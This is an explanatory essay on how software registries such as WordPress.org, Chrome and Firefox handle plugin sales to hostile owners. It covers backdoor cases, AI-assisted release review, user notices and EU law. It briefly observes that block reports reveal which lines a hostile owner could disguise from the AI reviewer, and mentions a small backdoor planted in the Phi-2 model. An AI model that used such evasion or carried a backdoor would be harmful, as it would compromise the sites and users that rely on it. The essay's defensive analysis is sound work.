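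These checks protect owners from thieves, but they did not stop the buyer of Essential Plugin, because the owners wanted to sell. mySites.guru's *The WordPress Plugin You Trusted Was Sold to an Attacker* (2026) describes the process as working as designed, but for a different problem. Since 2020, WordPress.org has also e-mailed a plugin's existing committers when someone adds a new one, a change dd32 proposed in *Plugin Security*. The e-mail could alert an owner to an intruder, but it doesn't help with a sale, because the seller already knows about the buyer.

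In 2022 the WordPress.org plugin team stopped the owners of featured and beta plugins from adding committers themselves. WP Tavern's *Plugin Directory Limits Ownership and Committer Changes* counted only 24 such plugins, while more than 59,000 others had no added protection. It also called manually approving every new committer a management nightmare for the team. In March 2026 WordPress.org let the owners of the 24 or so plugins add committers themselves again, according to *Featured plugins can't change committers* (dd32, 2026).

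WordPress.org leaves sellers to vet buyers. Its *Plugin Developer FAQ* warns that the vast majority of unsolicited offers are fraudulent, and advises developers to hand a plugin only to people they have vetted. That's good advice, but a seller has little to lose once the money arrives, and the users who will suffer from a bad choice have no say in it.

Someone who buys a working plugin faces neither the checks for adopting an abandoned plugin nor those for reopening a closed one. A volunteer who wants to adopt an abandoned plugin should first try to reach its developer and fix the code, and may be turned down even after a successful review. An owner who wants to reopen a closed plugin must pass a current security review.

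### Inspecting every release

Until June 2026, WordPress.org reviewed new plugins but sent out updates as soon as developers published them. On 5 June Matt Mullenweg, who leads the WordPress project, announced in *Protect The Shire* (2026) that every new plugin release would wait up to 24 hours before going out through automatic updates. He cited the Essential Plugin attack as one reason.

Plugin authors had been able to choose the delay since 11 August 2025, three days after the buyer of Essential Plugin released the backdoor (webhosting.today, 2026). A hostile owner was unlikely to choose it, so the important change was making it compulsory.

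During the wait, several AI models and a scanner called Jetpack Scan analyse the changes in the release. According to WordPress.org's *Automated Security Review*, the system cross-checks their results and gives each finding a risk score. If the highest score reaches a threshold, the system blocks the release. Sites keep receiving the previous version, and the plugin's page stays up.

The score measures risk regardless of intent, so a careless mistake can score as high as deliberate malware. This suits a change of owner quite well, because the reviewer only has to judge whether the new code is dangerous, without working out whether the buyer is honest.

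When the system blocks a release, it e-mails all the plugin's committers a list of the findings, with the file and line of each. This lets an honest developer fix the fault and publish again, which is nearly always faster than an appeal, but it also shows a hostile owner which lines to disguise. The next attempt goes through the regular review. If a plugin has recently changed hands, it would be sensible for a person to read whatever its owner publishes after a block.

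WordPress.org doesn't seem to have published the threshold or the rate of false alarms, so it's hard to judge how much trouble the review causes honest authors.

### The backdoor of 28 July

The review had a real test within two months. At 8:42 a.m. US Eastern time on 28 July, someone added a backdoor to Advanced Responsive Video Embedder, a plugin with about 20,000 active installations. Wordfence (2026), a WordPress security company, reports that the code would give administrator access to anyone who sent the site a certain string of characters. The string was in the plugin's public source code, so anyone who read the code could have used it.

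Wordfence's AI agent found the backdoor at 10:33. Its staff confirmed the finding and told WordPress.org ten minutes later, and WordPress.org closed the plugin to downloads at 11:09. The release was still pending, so automatic updates never delivered it.

According to *Automated security review for plugin releases* (davidperez, 2026), WordPress.org's review had also given the release a high score. At the time, a high score stopped a release only if a team member acted on it. WordPress.org added the automatic block after this case. It has also shortened the wait to six hours, which would still have been enough on 28 July, because the plugin was closed less than two and a half hours after the backdoor appeared.

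Wordfence thinks the attacker had probably gained access to the developer's account, which would make this a theft rather than a sale. The same review would apply if a buyer published the same code. But a fixed password in the source is fairly easy to spot, so catching one is weak evidence that review would catch subtler attacks. With Essential Plugin, the harmful instructions came later, from a server that no reviewer could inspect. An AI reviewer would probably still have flagged code that let a server choose what to run, but nobody seems to have published a test of this.

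The closure also hurt the plugin's developer. In a comment on Wordfence's report, he asked why Wordfence was telling people to delete the plugin when the backdoor had never reached users. Wordfence replied that anyone who had updated by hand or through a third party might have received it, and that it recommends removing any closed plugin. Blocking a single release does less harm to a developer in this position than closing the whole plugin, and it protects users who update automatically just as well.

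### Does a transfer trigger anything more?

WordPress.org apparently hasn't changed how it handles plugin transfers, since the *Plugin Developer FAQ* it updated on 30 June 2026 keeps the old rules. Its review treats a release the same way whether the owner wrote the plugin ten years ago or bought it last week. A transfer doesn't trigger a longer wait, a check on the buyer or a notice to users.

WordPress.org could use information it already has to select plugin updates for review after a change of owner. In 2020 Mika Epstein, a member of its plugin team, said that it recorded new committers and changes of owner internally. The plugin repository received over 3,000 commits on one day in June, too many to read by hand, but reading only the updates that follow a transfer might be manageable. The team carried out nearly 3,000 first reviews of new plugins in May 2026. If 100 plugins changed hands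 each month (an invented figure), one extra review for each would add about 3% to that work.

One review per transfer would not be enough, but reading every release for six months would take the team several times as much work. It could reasonably start with the plugins that have the most users.

The plugin review team is small and depends on volunteers, several of whom are sponsored by hosting and plugin companies. Its queue of new plugins reached about 1,050 in April before three new reviewers helped clear it. Marketplaces and large hosting companies profit from the trade in plugins, so they are obvious candidates to pay for more reviewers.

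### Telling users, or asking them again

ianatkins, in *Notify users of changes to plugin ownership*, asked WordPress.org in 2020 to announce new owners. He wanted a notice on the plugin's page, another in the site's dashboard with the first new release, and fresh consent if the plugin shared data. The request still appears to be open.

Even a seller who wants to tell every user about a change of ownership needs the registry's help. In WP Tavern's *Should WordPress Notify Users of Plugin Ownership Changes?*, Justin Tadlock describes his 2019 sale of Members, a plugin for managing what a site's users may do. He announced the sale on a blog, on social media and in the support forum, and the buyer was open about it too, but some users were only just finding out a year later.

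Notices also cover changes that a security review isn't meant to catch. WP User Avatar had 400,000 users when its owners turned it overnight into a full membership system. Dark Mode, a small plugin that changed the dashboard's colours, became a copy of a commercial text editor. Neither change introduced malware, but many users would have wanted to know who was behind it.

Epstein supported the request but expected to catch "MAYBE half of the changes", since a company can change hands while its account stays the same. A WP Tavern reader objected that a partial system could be worse than none, because users might take silence to mean that nothing had changed. The registry can reduce this risk by stating exactly what it knows, such as that a different account now controls the plugin, and it shouldn't promise to report every sale.

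Another reader went further and proposed re-consent, in which WordPress would stop updating a plugin until the user had acknowledged the new owner. A third, who repaired other people's sites, replied that 75% of the problems came from missing updates and that a compulsory step would cause more of them. The 75% figure is a personal estimate, but the concern is justified. Normally only the new owner can publish fixes under the old name, so a user who doesn't respond stays on a version that nobody is repairing.

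A dashboard notice seems right for most plugins. Requiring users to approve the change is easier to justify when the software reads e-mail, holds passwords or acts for an AI agent, or when a new owner asks for wider access. Even then, the registry should keep reminding people who haven't answered.

### Checking buyers and retiring names

A background check might have stopped the buyer of Essential Plugin, although the buyer's history in online gambling isn't proof of bad intentions. It would have found much less on Jia Tan. An attacker can also hire someone with a clean record, and an honest newcomer may have no record.

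Registries can more easily limit how much a new account receives at once. WordPress.org could have handed over Essential Plugin's 31 plugins a few at a time, with a review in between. Microsoft already takes about three weeks to transfer an Edge extension. The delay is a small inconvenience for an honest buyer and gives the seller time to report a fraudulent request, though it won't stop an attacker who is willing to wait.

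If registries retired a plugin's name at every sale, owners could no longer sell its user base. WordPress.org can't change a plugin's address or move its users to another one, so a buyer who had to use a new name would start with no installations, reviews or ratings. For a plugin with no income, this would remove most of what a hostile buyer pays for. But it would also leave thousands of sites on an abandoned plugin whenever an honest owner wanted to hand one over.

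Retirement makes more sense when there is no successor. If a plugin's only developer dies, WordPress.org removes the developer's access so no one can misuse it. It then looks for friends or colleagues to take over, and closes the plugin if it finds nobody reliable. PyPI, by contrast, lets a stranger register a deleted project's name immediately, and Hugging Face has protected only some old names.

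WordPress.org also rejects submissions that use the names of popular plugins it has never hosted, and asks the real developers to get in touch. A WordPress site looks for updates by comparing the names of its plugin folders with those in the directory. If a stranger could register the name of a plugin distributed elsewhere, sites using that plugin would offer the stranger's code as an update.

### Chrome and Firefox extensions

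The two main browser stores also let an extension keep its users and reputation when its owner changes. The Chrome entries are based on replies in Google's developer forum by Van Damme (2022) and to CB. The Firefox entries are based on Mozilla's guidance for developers.

| | Chrome Web Store | Mozilla's add-on store |
|---|---|---|
| How an extension moves | The owner asks Google's support staff to move it | The owner adds the buyer as an owner and leaves; Mozilla's staff take no part |
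| What stays the same | ID, users, reviews, ratings and creation date | ID, users, reviews and ratings |
| Automatic notice to users | None | None |
| Extra review because of the transfer | None announced | None announced |

According to Google's *Empower your team with expanded roles in the Developer Dashboard*, administrators of a Chrome publisher account can add and remove members. A seller can therefore make the buyer an administrator and leave without asking Google to transfer anything.

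The Chrome and Mozilla stores both review new versions under their general rules, and Mozilla's staff check each update of the extensions it recommends. However, Chrome's "Featured" badge stays on an extension when its ownership changes. Suspending the badge until someone has looked at the new owner's first releases would take Google very little effort, and users would no longer see an endorsement that the new owner hadn't earned.

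Google has tightened its rules on data instead. Walton (2026) announced in *Chrome Web Store policy updates* that developers must tell users if their handling of data changes after installation. CyberInsider reports that the new policy took effect on 1 August 2026 and limits collection to what an extension's stated purpose strictly requires. An honest buyer who wants to add analytics must now consider whether the policy allows it. A thief will ignore the rules, but they give Google a clear reason to remove an extension whose new owner starts collecting more data.

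### Urgent fixes and small authors

A waiting period that stops a backdoor also delays security fixes. The security company Patchstack found that attackers exploit about half of high-impact WordPress vulnerabilities within 24 hours, according to webhosting.today. The weighted median time to the first attack was five hours, so even a six-hour wait can be too long. Attackers can also compare the fix with the old code in the public repository while most sites are still waiting for it.

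webhosting.today understood in June that site owners could skip the wait by updating from the dashboard, but davidperez writes that these one-click updates wait too. A firewall can cover the gap for some sites. After the July backdoor, Wordfence gave its paying customers a new rule the same day and scheduled it for free users 30 days later, so those who pay nothing would have stayed exposed longest.

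The best reply is to end the wait as soon as the review finishes. Mullenweg expects that the 24-hour wait could eventually shrink to minutes. But a very short wait would give outsiders less time to inspect updates, and Wordfence needed 1 hour and 51 minutes to find the July backdoor. A registry could release low-risk updates quickly when the owner hasn't changed for years, and keep the full wait for recently transferred plugins. It shouldn't exempt every update that an author labels a security fix, because a hostile owner can use that label falsely.

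Small authors also object that rules that scare off buyers lower the value of a plugin, which may be all they have to show for years of unpaid work. But notices and reviews don't forbid a sale, and a buyer who wants a plugin for its paying customers can accept both. Authors would mainly lose offers from buyers who need users not to notice the sale, and some of those offers are generous.

Authors who want to stop maintaining a plugin also need a way to do so without selling it. WordPress.org lets developers close their own plugins if they have fewer than 10,000 users, and recommends that developers who can no longer support a plugin say so on its page. Registries could also list plugins whose owners are looking for a successor, and review the successor's first release, as the WordPress.org team does for abandoned plugins.

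### Sales the registry can't see

Epstein compared the sale of a whole plugin company to Microsoft's purchase of Skype, after which updates continued. ianatkins suggested watching for a new website or e-mail domain, which would catch some buyers but also flag many companies that had only rebranded.

A registry could also require owners to report a sale within, say, 30 days. Honest companies would mostly comply, and although a hostile one wouldn't, the registry could then remove its plugins for breaking the rule without proving that the code was malicious. Inspecting every release is better protection because it works even if nobody reports a sale.

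### Who checks the registry?

A registry that can block updates can also misuse that power. *What could site owners do when WordPress.org cut off updates?* (Robertson, 2026) describes two earlier disputes. In September 2024 WordPress.org cut off the hosting company WP Engine, which set up its own update service and went to court to regain access. WordPress.org also used a routine update to switch sites from the free version of Advanced Custom Fields, a WP Engine plugin, to a different plugin. Site owners who wanted to stay with the original had to choose to do so, but they might never have seen that option in their dashboard.

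That was also a change of control, and the registry itself carried it out. Robertson has a stake in the argument because she works for a competitor of WP Engine and helps run FAIR, a project for distributing WordPress software independently. But she asks only that site owners be able to see which version they are being offered and who can review a decision to withhold one.

At present, an author who disputes a block appeals to the same plugin team that runs the review. An independent reviewer would be better, at least for blocks that last more than a few days and when the registry gives a name to someone else against the owner's wishes.

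### What European law requires

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (Regulation 2024/2847) sets security rules for software and connected devices sold in the EU. Its requirement to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents has applied since 11 September 2026, and most of its other rules apply from 11 December 2027.

The Act assigns duties based on who markets the product and whether someone makes a *substantial modification*, rather than on the sale itself. A substantial modification is a later change that affects the product's compliance with the security requirements or alters its intended purpose. Anyone who makes such a change and supplies the result commercially takes on the manufacturer's duties, at least for the part they changed. An ordinary security fix normally doesn't count, but turning a colour-scheme plugin into a text editor probably would.

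A buyer that sells a plugin under its own name would normally become the manufacturer. If it buys the whole company instead, the company keeps its duties because it is still the same legal person. The kind of sale that is hardest for a registry to detect therefore raises the fewest legal difficulties.

Article 13 requires a manufacturer that is about to close, and so can no longer meet its duties, to tell the authorities beforehand and, as far as possible, its users. That would help when a company disappears and leaves its domain to expire. The rule doesn't require a founder who sells one plugin and stays in business to tell anyone.

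The Act also leaves out many of the projects in question, because it generally doesn't cover open-source software that its developers don't monetise, such as a package that one volunteer hands to another. Under its recitals, merely hosting software in an open repository doesn't count as supplying it on the market, so a registry has no general duty under the Act to vet new owners. Organisations that support open-source projects intended for commercial use have lighter duties as "stewards", including a written cybersecurity policy.

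The EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) is the relevant law for AI models. Since 2 August 2025, providers of general-purpose models have had to document their models, publish a summary of the training data and follow a copyright policy. Providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Open-source models are exempt from some of the documentation unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026.

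Someone who modifies another provider's model can become a provider too, with duties limited to the modification. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines suggest that this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that trained the original. Most fine-tuning uses far less. The threshold keeps small developers from having to document a model they didn't build, but it has little to do with how dangerous a change is. A new owner could plant a backdoor as small as Tanveer's in Phi-2 and stay far below the threshold.
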